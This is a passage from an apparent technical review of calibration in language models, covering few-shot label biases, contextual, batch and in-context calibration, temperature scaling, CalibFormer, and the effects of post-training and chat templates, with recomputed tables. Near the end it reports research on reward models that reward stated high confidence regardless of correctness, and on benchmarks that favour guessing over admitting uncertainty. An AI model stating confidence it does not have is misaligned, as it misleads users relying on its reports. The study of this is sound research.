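|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 1.39 | 3.92 / 0.214 | 0.65 / 0.821 | 0.60 / 0.819 | 0.44 / 0.865 |
| CB | 1.10 | 3.86 / 0.193 | 1.27 / 0.566 | 0.94 / 0.629 | 0.82 / 0.577 |
| DBpedia | 2.64 | 4.11 / 0.078 | 1.44 / 0.578 | 0.85 / 0.705 | 0.72 / 0.671 |

Without examples, entropy on all three tasks is far above the maximum possible if the model chose only among the labels. On AGNews, the entropy equals that of an even choice among about 50 tokens, so the model must have given much of its probability to tokens that were not labels. The size of that share depends on how widely the model spread it. If the model spread it evenly over 100 tokens, the share was at least 0.57. Even if the model spread it over LLaMA's whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the share was at least 0.22.

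On AGNews, the first example causes most of the change in both figures, and adding three more hardly changes either. This fits the idea that the first example mainly shows the model the format, and that one example is enough to do so.

Naming the options in the question does not always keep the model's probability on those options. Each CB question ends with "true, false, or neither?", but zero-shot entropy was still 3.86. The model may have assigned probability to a line break, a capital letter or the start of a full sentence. Even with one example, entropy stayed above 1.10, the maximum for three labels, so some probability still went to other tokens.

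Zhang and colleagues also measured the length, or norm, of the vector that the network passes to its last layer. On AGNews, the norm rose from 78.8 to 92.3 with the first example and then stayed flat, as confidence did. On CB, it rose from 88.4 to 91.7 and then fell to 87.9 with eight examples, while entropy kept falling. The norm therefore adds little to the argument. They used it only as a substitute for the vector's direction, which is harder to summarise.

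Another of their experiments separates the format from the content of the examples. They gave LLaMA-7B film reviews from SST-2 with different examples, with one labelled example repeated, or with one review repeated several times before a single label:

| Prompt | Accuracy: 2 / 4 / 8 | ECE: 2 / 4 / 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 0.877 / 0.917 / 0.954 | 0.132 / 0.108 / 0.064 |
| Same labelled example repeated | 0.693 / 0.801 / 0.820 | 0.155 / 0.117 / 0.111 |
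| Same review repeated, one label | 0.668 / 0.657 / 0.607 | 0.208 / 0.220 / 0.219 |

Repeating a labelled example shows the format again without adding new information about the task. Accuracy rose by 13 points and ECE fell when the number of copies increased from two to eight, so repeating the format does seem to help. Different examples worked much better, however. They cover more kinds of review and usually include both labels, while eight copies of one example include only one label. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

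### Checking the confidence figures against ECE

The confidence figures above do not all fit the calibration errors in the same paper. As noted earlier, ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the reported zero-shot figures for CB break this rule. The rule also holds for averages over repetitions of the experiment. AGNews passes with 0, 1, 4 and 8 examples, but CB fails again with eight:

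| CB | Accuracy | Confidence | Smallest possible ECE | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 examples | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0.069 |
| 1 example | 0.696 | 0.566 | 0.130 | 0.312 |
| 4 examples | 0.814 | 0.629 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| 8 examples | 0.796 | 0.577 | 0.219 | 0.181 |

An appendix table gives higher ECE values for all four rows. Its figure of 0.359 for eight examples would remove the second contradiction, but its zero-shot figure of 0.143 is still far too low.

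The likely explanation is that the confidence averages use raw probabilities, while the ECE figures use renormalized ones. An ECE of 0.069 at an accuracy of 0.500 requires an average confidence between 0.431 and 0.569, which renormalized probabilities could easily produce. If so, the three CB labels together held very roughly 34% to 45% of the probability when the prompt contained no examples.

Renormalizing over the labels cancels any shift of probability to them from other words. If Zhang and colleagues renormalized throughout, format learning that consists of that shift alone can't explain the fall in ECE on AGNews from 0.261 to 0.043, and the example must also have changed the relative probabilities the model gave the four labels.

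### Leaning towards particular labels

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described three biases that affected such preferences in GPT-3. The versions they tested were much weaker than current models, but later corrections build on their account.

- **Majority label bias** favours labels that occur often in the prompt. On a test of factual knowledge with four examples, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have.
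- **Recency bias** favours labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
- **Common token bias** favours words that are frequent in the training text. On DBpedia, whose categories are equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Recency bias makes the order of examples important. When Zhao and colleagues used one pair of film reviews as examples, the smallest GPT-3 version in their tests classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. When they swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%.

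Zhao and colleagues conclude that these biases usually shift the model's whole output distribution. Suppose the shift adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of "Positive":

ln [p(Positive) / p(Negative)] = log-odds from the review + b

In the two-example prompt described at the start, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 when the review was just "N/A", which corresponds to b = ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48. If a review should get 0.70 for "Positive", this bias raises the model's confidence to 0.79. If it should get 0.70 for "Negative", the bias lowers the confidence to 0.59. The model is then overconfident in "Positive" and underconfident in "Negative", so its average confidence can look reasonable even though both kinds of answer are miscalibrated.

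### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration, the method described at the start, divides out the shift that the "N/A" input reveals:

corrected score(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

Suppose the model assigns a review 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", a masking symbol and an empty string.

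The method improved accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model went from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews. The method also reduced the accuracy loss that a first example can cause. On DBpedia, adding one example cut the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model repeating that example's label. With the correction, adding the example raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%.

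None of these results concern calibration in the sense of matching confidence to correctness. The published formula applies a softmax to the corrected scores, which would distort them if someone used them as probabilities. With two labels and no bias, a model that is completely certain of its answer would have corrected scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax would turn into a confidence of only 0.88. The distortion doesn't affect Zhao and colleagues' results because they use only the label with the highest score.

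A more sensible choice is to rescale the scores so that they add to 1, but accuracy and calibration can still move in opposite directions. Consider 100 invented reviews and the same "N/A" probabilities as before:

| Reviews | Answer, confidence and number correct before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clearly positive | Positive, 0.80, 32 correct | Positive, 0.71, 32 correct |
| 20 unclear | Positive, 0.55, 8 correct | Negative, 0.57, 12 correct |
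| 40 clearly negative | Negative, 0.80, 32 correct | Negative, 0.87, 32 correct |
| All | 72% correct, ECE 0.03 | 76% correct, ECE 0.07 |

The correction fixes four answers by moving the unclear reviews across the boundary. But it also shifts the model's confidence on the 80 clear reviews, which was already right, and more than doubles the calibration error. If the bias had affected every review equally, the same correction would have improved both accuracy and calibration. The input without content shows how biased the model is when it has no evidence, but not whether the bias is as strong when the evidence is clear.

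### Batch calibration and a recent test

Batch calibration estimates the model's bias from real, unlabelled questions rather than an artificial input. It averages the model's predictions over a batch of these questions, treats the average as the bias and removes it from each prediction. If the model gives "Positive" an average probability of 0.70 on a batch of reviews, the method makes "Positive" harder to choose. This is reasonable when both labels are about equally common, but if 70% of the reviews really are positive, the method wrongly treats their true frequency as bias.

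Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested both methods with newer models on computer logs, half of them from normal operation and half showing an anomaly. They used Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B on four data sets, with no examples, two fixed examples, or the three labelled log extracts most similar to the one in question. They counted a set-up as one-sided if the model chose "anomaly" less than 15% or more than 85% of the time:

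| Prompt | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

One-sided predictions therefore also occur in models newer than GPT-3, and neither correction reduced them much. Patel and colleagues measured the balance of predictions, which does not directly measure calibration, because a model could answer at random and still have perfect balance.

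Their supplementary runs suggest one reason for the failure. Without examples, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "anomaly" for 92% of the extracts in one data set and 11% in another, although the instruction and the labels were the same. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaned the same way as Claude on all four data sets. An input such as "N/A" would produce the same correction for all four, so it couldn't fix a lean towards "anomaly" on some and towards "normal" on others. The lean seems to depend on the logs as well as the label words. Patel and colleagues ran each model only once and did not try the corrections on either.

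### Similar examples and the order of examples

Similar examples also improve calibration, mostly by raising accuracy. As described earlier, Dhar and colleagues found that Phi-4-mini's average calibration error was 25.7% with random examples and 18.3% with similar ones. Its average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 69.8%. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence also rose, from about 84.7% to 88.1%, and the error fell because accuracy rose more.

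Similar examples also make label bias harder to define. If a customer asks about a declined card, a search for similar examples will return several labelled card_declined. These examples make the model more likely to choose that label, as they should. Dhar and colleagues point out that subtracting this effect as a bias can lower both accuracy and calibration. This may also be why contextual calibration made two of the balanced set-ups one-sided in the test on computer logs.

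To measure the effect of order, Dhar and colleagues put the examples in five random orders and averaged the resulting probabilities. Phi-4-mini's error fell from 25.7% to 21.4% with random examples and from 18.3% to 14.1% with similar ones, while accuracy rose by less than one point. Averaging can only lower confidence or leave it the same:

highest average probability ≤ average of the highest probabilities

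If a model gives "Positive" 0.95 with the examples in one order and "Negative" 0.85 in another, its average confidence over the two orders is 0.90. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative", so its confidence falls to 0.55. Averaging removes confidence that depended on the order, but it requires five times as many passes through the model. The benefit varied a lot by task. With random examples, error fell from 15.3% to 8.4% on Amazon Counterfactual, but only from 21.8% to 21.2% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, so most of the overconfidence on MedQA must persist whatever the order.

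### A label-bias correction that made calibration worse

In-Context Calibration estimates label bias from the examples in the prompt. It hides each example's label in turn, has the model predict that label from the other examples, and averages the k resulting distributions into P̄. It then subtracts the logarithm of this average from the logits for the real question:

corrected z(y) = z(y) − ln P̄(y)

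When Dhar and colleagues applied the correction method to Phi-4-mini with random examples, average calibration error rose from 25.7% to 27.8% and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.2%. The method helped on WildGuard, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.1% and error fell from 46.5% to 43.0%. On Massive Intent, which has 60 possible labels, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 51.1% and error rose from 21.2% to 28.9%.

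The number of labels may explain part of the damage. A prompt with ten examples can't include most of 60 labels, so P̄ is tiny for many of them, and subtracting its logarithm raises their scores a lot. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.90 and an unrelated label 0.02, and their averages over the examples are 0.30 and 0.005. The corrected scores are then proportional to 0.90/0.30 = 3 and 0.02/0.005 = 4, so the unrelated label scores higher. The number of labels can't be the only reason, because accuracy also fell on Amazon Counterfactual, from 78.0% to 69.6%, and that dataset has only two labels. With few examples, P̄ may simply reflect which ones the researcher drew.

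Removing one estimate of label bias left Phi-4-mini's overconfidence in place, but this failure doesn't rule out label bias in the model.

### What one temperature can fix

Temperature scaling tests whether a model's confidence is wrong in the same direction on every answer. Researchers usually choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data. A T above 1 lowers every confidence value, and a T below 1 raises every one. The method can therefore correct a model that is overconfident throughout, but not one that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

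In these two invented cases, half of the answers have a confidence of 0.90 and half have 0.65, and each question has two options:

| Case | Confidence before | Share correct | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform overconfidence, T = 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mixed errors, T = 1.46 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the best temperature cuts ECE from 0.11 to zero. In the second, it cuts ECE only from 0.175 to 0.157, because improving the first group's calibration worsens the second group's.

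Scaling-binning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, allows more flexible corrections. It fits a function from confidence to corrected confidence, sorts the fitted values into bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each value with the average fitted value in its bin. With ten bins, the corrected model can have only ten different confidence values.

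### Temperature and scaling-binning on LLaMA-2

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on the base model LLaMA-2-7B, using labelled training data in three ways. In the first, they fitted the correction on zero-shot prompts and applied it to every prompt. In the second, they fitted it separately for each number of examples, and in the third, separately for each fixed prompt.

Some of the averages in their temperature table don't match the values in the same rows. On SST-2, the table gives an average of 0.139 for temperatures fitted to each number of examples, which would be worse than no correction. The six values in the row average 0.082. On CB, the printed averages of 0.209 and 0.214 for the first two ways of fitting also suggest that temperature scaling did harm, but the rows average 0.177 and 0.196. These are recomputed averages over prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples:

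| Task | No correction | Temperature: zero-shot fit | Temperature: fit per number of examples | Temperature: fit per prompt | Scaling-binning: fit per number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| CB | 0.209 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.098 |
| RTE | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| AGNews | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.009 |

The corrected figures support a milder version of the paper's conclusion. Temperature scaling usually helped a little, and helped most when Zhang and colleagues fitted it to one prompt. This suggests different examples create errors of different sizes or directions.

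A temperature fitted for one prompt may not work for another. On AGNews, the temperature that Zhang and colleagues fitted without examples lowered the zero-shot error from 0.089 to 0.067 but raised the error for every prompt with examples. With one example, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.087. If the first example changes how the model distributes probability, there is little reason to expect a temperature fitted without examples to still work.

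Temperature scaling can make a model well calibrated even when it does little better than guessing. On CB, it cut the zero-shot error from 0.125 to 0.015, but the model's zero-shot accuracy was only 0.339, almost exactly what guessing among three labels would give. A high temperature makes the three probabilities nearly equal, so confidence approaches one third, close to the model's accuracy. With one example, the three ways of fitting the temperature gave errors of 0.252, 0.357 and 0.217, compared with 0.316 before correction.

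On SST-2 with one example, even a temperature fitted to one-example prompts reduced error only from 0.223 to 0.197. Label bias could explain this. If the only example is positive, the model may be overconfident in "Positive" and underconfident in "Negative", and a single temperature can't correct both. The model's accuracy with one example also varied a lot between repetitions (standard deviation 0.140), which is consistent with label bias. But Zhang and colleagues don't report errors by label for this model, so the explanation is untested.

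Scaling-binning brought ECE to about 0.01 on SST-2 and AGNews. It did less well on CB and RTE, and on RTE, using a separate temperature for each prompt gave a slightly lower average ECE. Zhang and colleagues report that scaling-binning brings calibration errors below 0.1. Most of the averages are below that level, but individual values reach 0.130 on CB and 0.117 on RTE.

The large improvements probably came from the fitted function's ability to lower confidence in one range and raise it in another. Binning alone probably didn't cause them, since ordinary ECE already lets errors within a bin cancel. The low ECE values don't show that the corrected confidence is useful. A correction that replaced every confidence value with the model's average accuracy would also have an ECE near zero, and Zhang and colleagues report no Brier scores or AUROC that would rule this out.

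### Temperatures fitted on the prompt's own examples

Dhar and colleagues had much more success with temperature scaling, even though they fitted the temperature using only the labelled examples already in the prompt. As the model reads the prompt, it assigns probabilities to each example's possible labels based on the examples before it. The researcher finds the temperature that gives these predictions the lowest log loss against the true labels, then applies it to the real question. Phi-4-mini's average error fell from 25.7% to 9.1%.

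These are the averages with random examples, before and after this correction and after CalibFormer, the method Dhar and colleagues propose. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the labels, so it can range from 0 to 2:

| Model | Calibration error, %: none / temperature / CalibFormer | Brier score: none / temperature / CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 / 9.1 / 7.2 | 0.646 / 0.575 / 0.560 |
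| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 / 7.6 / 5.5 | 0.406 / 0.372 / 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 / 7.3 / 4.9 | 0.308 / 0.321 / 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 / 8.2 / 4.5 | 0.246 / 0.261 / 0.223 |

The temperature improved both calibration error and the Brier score for Phi-4-mini and Gemma. For Qwen and Gemini, it lowered calibration error but worsened the Brier score, meaning that their confidence matched accuracy better on average but their probabilities were worse overall.

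Fitting a temperature to a handful of labels could cause this. If the model predicts every example correctly, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the search stops at its lower limit of 0.01. Confidence in the next answer is then almost 1. A model with 90% accuracy gets all five independent examples right 59% of the time, but its next answer is wrong in one case out of ten. If the model happens to make several mistakes on the examples in another prompt, the fitted temperature is high and its confidence is too low. Some of these errors in confidence cancel in the average, but the Brier score counts each one. A model that needs little correction gains less from the fitted temperature, and the noise harms its calibration just as much.

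### How CalibFormer works

CalibFormer is a small transformer, with 0.61 million parameters, that predicts whether a language model's next answer is correct. Like the temperature method, it treats the examples in the prompt as a small test with known answers. It works in four steps:

1. The language model predicts the label of each example in turn and then the answer to the real question.
2. For every prediction, the researcher records the highest and second-highest label probabilities. Three more numbers describe the previous prediction: whether it was correct, the probability it gave the true label, and the squared error of that probability.
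3. CalibFormer reads the whole sequence and outputs a probability that the last answer is correct.
4. A search finds the temperature at which the model's top label has this probability, which also gives corrected values for the other labels.

Suppose a model predicts five examples with a confidence of about 0.97 each and gets two of them wrong. If it then answers the real question with a confidence of 0.97, CalibFormer should output a much lower confidence. It doesn't change the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

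Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on the predictions of three open models on ten tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. They trained it only on predictions from the sixth position onwards, so that it always had some evidence from earlier examples. To widen the range of errors in the training data, they flattened some of the models' probabilities and replaced some true labels with random draws from the models' predictions.

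CalibFormer should avoid the problem with fitted temperatures because its many training sequences include some in which a wrong prediction follows five correct ones. It improved the average Brier score for all four models, but it was not always the best method. On When2Call, the simple temperature reduced Phi-4-mini's error from 36.4% to 11.6%, while CalibFormer reduced it to 13.1%. On Amazon Counterfactual with similar examples, Qwen was already well calibrated, and CalibFormer raised its error from 4.3% to 6.3%.

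Simpler versions of CalibFormer reduce calibration error almost as much as the full method. Average error over the three open models was 18.1% without correction and 5.41% with CalibFormer. A version that used only the model's confidence and the correctness of its earlier predictions reached 5.47%, and logistic regression on the average features of the examples reached 5.74%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning, across many tasks, how success on the examples relates to success on the next question, and the transformer adds little. Isotonic calibration, which fits a flexible curve only to the examples in the prompt, reached 11.06%, so a flexible method without enough data does worse than a single rule learned across many tasks.

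CalibFormer is also limited to classification, and it needs a separate call for each example when a closed model doesn't return probabilities for text in the prompt.

### Why the two papers disagree about temperature

Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not solve miscalibration under few-shot prompting, while Dhar and colleagues found it a strong method. Their models may make different kinds of errors. Phi-4-mini and Gemma may be overconfident on nearly all questions, which a single temperature can largely correct. The base model LLaMA-2-7B may be overconfident in some labels or prompts and underconfident in others. The success of scaling-binning on SST-2 and AGNews fits this explanation, as does the failure of In-Context Calibration on Phi-4-mini.

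The evidence is indirect, and the papers disagree less than they seem to. After temperature scaling, LLaMA-2-7B had an average calibration error of about 8% on SST-2 and AGNews, close to the 9.1% that remained for Phi-4-mini. Much of the difference in improvement comes from the starting error, which was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini and less than 10% for LLaMA-2-7B on those two tasks. The papers also use different tasks and different versions of ECE.

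Dhar and colleagues fitted a new temperature for every question's prompt, which might be another reason for their better results. But Zhang and colleagues also fitted one for each fixed prompt, with far more labelled data, and SST-2 error fell only from 0.099 to 0.077. A direct test would be to give both kinds of model the same prompts and questions and report the signed calibration gap for each label and confidence range. Uniform overconfidence would produce positive gaps throughout, while mixed errors would produce gaps in both directions.

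## How post-training and the chat format affect the comparison

A base model's prompt often includes several solved examples, while an assistant usually gets a plain request inside a chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Comparing a few-shot result for a base model with a zero-shot result for an assistant changes the weights, the format and the number of examples at once, so a difference in calibration can't be attributed to any one of them.

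No one seems to have published a count of how often such comparisons occur, but the format, at least, appears to vary often. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that all earlier work tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a base model on plain prompts with its post-trained version on chat-formatted ones, and acknowledges that this mixes the effects of post-training and the template. The studies discussed below give base and post-trained models the same number of examples, so the effects of example count and post-training are confounded mainly when a reader compares results from different papers. For example, the LLaMA curves described earlier come from base models, while the six-shot results on open-ended questions come from post-trained ones.

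### Separating post-training from the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU without solved examples. For each, they tested the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter.

| Model | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain prompt | ECE: post-trained, template | Accuracy: base / template |
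|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% / 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% / 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% / 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% / 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% / 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% / 74.5% |

On average, post-training added 13 points of ECE and the chat template added about 3. None of the prompts contained examples, so a gap of about 16 points between a few-shot base model and a zero-shot assistant could arise even if examples had no effect.

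The averages hide large differences between model families. For the two Llama models, the template worsened calibration about as much as post-training did (4.9 points against 5.1 for the smaller model, and 2.9 against 2.2 for the larger). For Qwen3 4B, post-training worsened it by almost 20 points and the template by almost nothing.

The test also seems to have used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because 15 of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so most of the base models may be close to perfectly calibrated. The average effect of post-training is too large to be noise. The template's effect is uncertain for any single model, although it has the same sign in all six.

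It is also unclear how they scored these answers. They describe scoring all four options, but some of the figures are too high for that. The squared errors over four options add up to at most 2 when the top answer is wrong and at most 1 when it is right. At Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58.1%, the highest possible all-option Brier score is therefore

(0.419 × 2 + 0.581 × 1) / 4 = 0.355

The reported Brier score is 0.416 and the reported ECE is 0.421. A model that always had a confidence of 1 would score 0.419 on both if only the top answers counted, so the figures in this first experiment look like top-answer scores.

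### The same answer in the assistant's turn or the user's

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the post-trained models an answer and asked how confident they were in it. One prompt put the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it. The other put both the question and the answer in the user's message. On MMLU, the researchers used the all-option scoring described earlier, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

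They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a verbal scale of seven steps from "very low" to "very high". This table shows how much higher ECE was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn:

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of six open models | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| MMLU without listed options | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
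| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

Average confidence on MMLU was also higher in the assistant's turn, by 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 for the three methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". If sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, were the main influence, they would expect the opposite. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give.

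The evidence doesn't fully support the name. On MMLU, the researchers inserted every option in turn, so the model "owned" many answers that it would not have chosen. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so some of the effect could come from that difference in wording rather than from the position of the answer.

All-option scoring also affects how to interpret the MMLU gains. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged, depending on the method, from 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% in the user's turn. When confidence is this inflated, lowering it for every option reduces ECE even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The smaller but consistent differences on questions without listed options suggest that the effect also occurs outside this set-up.

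Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This requires no retraining, but how much calibration it recovers depends on the method used to measure confidence. Average ECE for P(True) fell from 0.288 to 0.190, still about twice the base models' 0.096. For the verbal scale, it fell from 0.501 to 0.240, better than the base models' 0.340.

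### A result that points the other way

Tao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about post-training. They compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro and report that post-training improved calibration for all three of their confidence measures, but their appendix supports only part of this. In all six pairs of models, post-training lowered the ECE of stated percentages but raised the ECE of token probabilities. The calibration of hedging improved in four pairs and got worse in two.

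The studies have two models in common, which makes the real disagreement easier to see. For Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the post-trained figures here are those without the template:

| Confidence value | Qwen3 4B: base / post-trained | Qwen3 30B: base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-letter probability, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 0.043 / 0.240 | 0.040 / 0.113 |
| Whole-response probability, Tao and colleagues | 0.324 / 0.418 | 0.253 / 0.269 |
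| Stated percentage for every option, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 0.454 / 0.585 | 0.404 / 0.584 |
| Stated percentage for the chosen answer, Tao and colleagues | 0.403 / 0.370 | 0.324 / 0.264 |

For token probabilities, the two studies agree that post-training makes calibration worse. They disagree about stated percentages, and there the difference in scoring could be enough to explain the conflict. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and state these percentages:

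| Invented model | Confidence in its own answer | Confidence in each other option | ECE, own answer | ECE, all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Post-trained | 90% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The post-trained model is slightly better calibrated on the answers it chooses and much worse on answers that someone else supplies, so both papers could be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could easily test this by rescoring only each model's top answer in their existing data.

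Differences in the prompt and the questions could matter too. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions as detailed as those in Tao and colleagues' prompt, so their percentages may be less meaningful. Dropping the responses that broke the format could also leave one model with easier questions than the other. MMLU-Pro is also harder and has up to ten options. Neither study varies any of these factors on its own, and Tao and colleagues don't separate the effect of post-training from that of the template.

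Higher accuracy explains some, but not all, of the improvement that Tao and colleagues found. For Qwen3 30B, accuracy rose by 5.8 points and the ECE of stated percentages fell by 6.0, which is consistent with stated confidence hardly changing. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points but ECE fell by 3.3, so the post-trained model probably stated slightly lower confidence.

Two other studies gave base and post-trained models the same number of examples and found that post-training harms calibration. Zhang and colleagues compared LLaMA with Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat. The fine-tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated, especially Vicuna and especially on reasoning tasks. The results are averaged over prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples, so they don't show whether examples affect the two kinds of model differently.

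Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used five-shot prompts throughout and measured confidence by how often 50 responses to each open-ended question agreed in meaning. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

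### Proposed causes

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models should be calibrated. Pretraining minimises log loss. If a model has 70% confidence on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time, giving its top answers less probability on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They argue, with only partial proofs, that pretraining makes these adjustments when they are easy to learn.

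This argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written responses with the same loss, but not to training that maximises a reward or fits people's preferences. To test the difference, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

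*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) blames "preference collapse". As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, training on human preferences leads the model to ignore alternative answers that might be correct, which concentrates probability on the favourite. The standard formula behind DPO shows how this can happen. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point, the trained model's probabilities are

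p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose that before post-training, a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first has a reward 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, post-training multiplies the first answer's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.92. If that answer is still right only 60% of the time, the model was calibrated before and is now overconfident by 32 percentage points.

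Supervised fine-tuning may also concentrate probability, even without preference training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random draws from specified distributions. It measured the distance between the draws and the target on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The distance was larger after instruction tuning by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral model's developers say it was tuned only with supervised fine-tuning, not human feedback. Random sampling is a different task from answering questions with the right confidence, so this result doesn't contradict the three-way Mistral comparison.

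Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation for stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They tested reward models, which score responses during post-training, on pairs of identical responses, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) attached and the other with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether the response was good or bad. A language model trained to maximize this reward would learn to state high confidence regardless of correctness.

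Their training experiments seem at first to give this explanation mixed support. They trained Llama3-8B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and report that calibration got worse. For direct answers, however, ECE fell after PPO on four of six data sets. Accuracy rose on those four, each time by more than ECE fell. On Commonsense QA, for example, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% while ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, stated confidence rose slightly on all six data sets, and ECE fell on four of them because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

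Leng and colleagues ran a stronger test, comparing two versions of PPO whose training prompts sometimes asked for a confidence score. The first used the ordinary reward model, and ECE rose above its starting value on five of the six data sets. The second used a reward model retrained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. ECE was lower with the second version on all six data sets, and on Commonsense QA it was 0.121 instead of 0.222. Because both versions used the same prompts, the reward model's preference for confidence does seem to cause part of the problem.

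Scoring rules may add to it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, points out that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a blind guess is the better choice. A developer who trains for such scores has no reason to preserve honest uncertainty.

### Reasoning before the answer

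Written reasoning raises accuracy on hard questions, but studies disagree about its effect on calibration. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA was badly overconfident when it wrote an explanation before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that reasoning broke calibration in mathematics, but their base models became underconfident. Tao and colleagues report that Qwen3's reasoning mode improves calibration.

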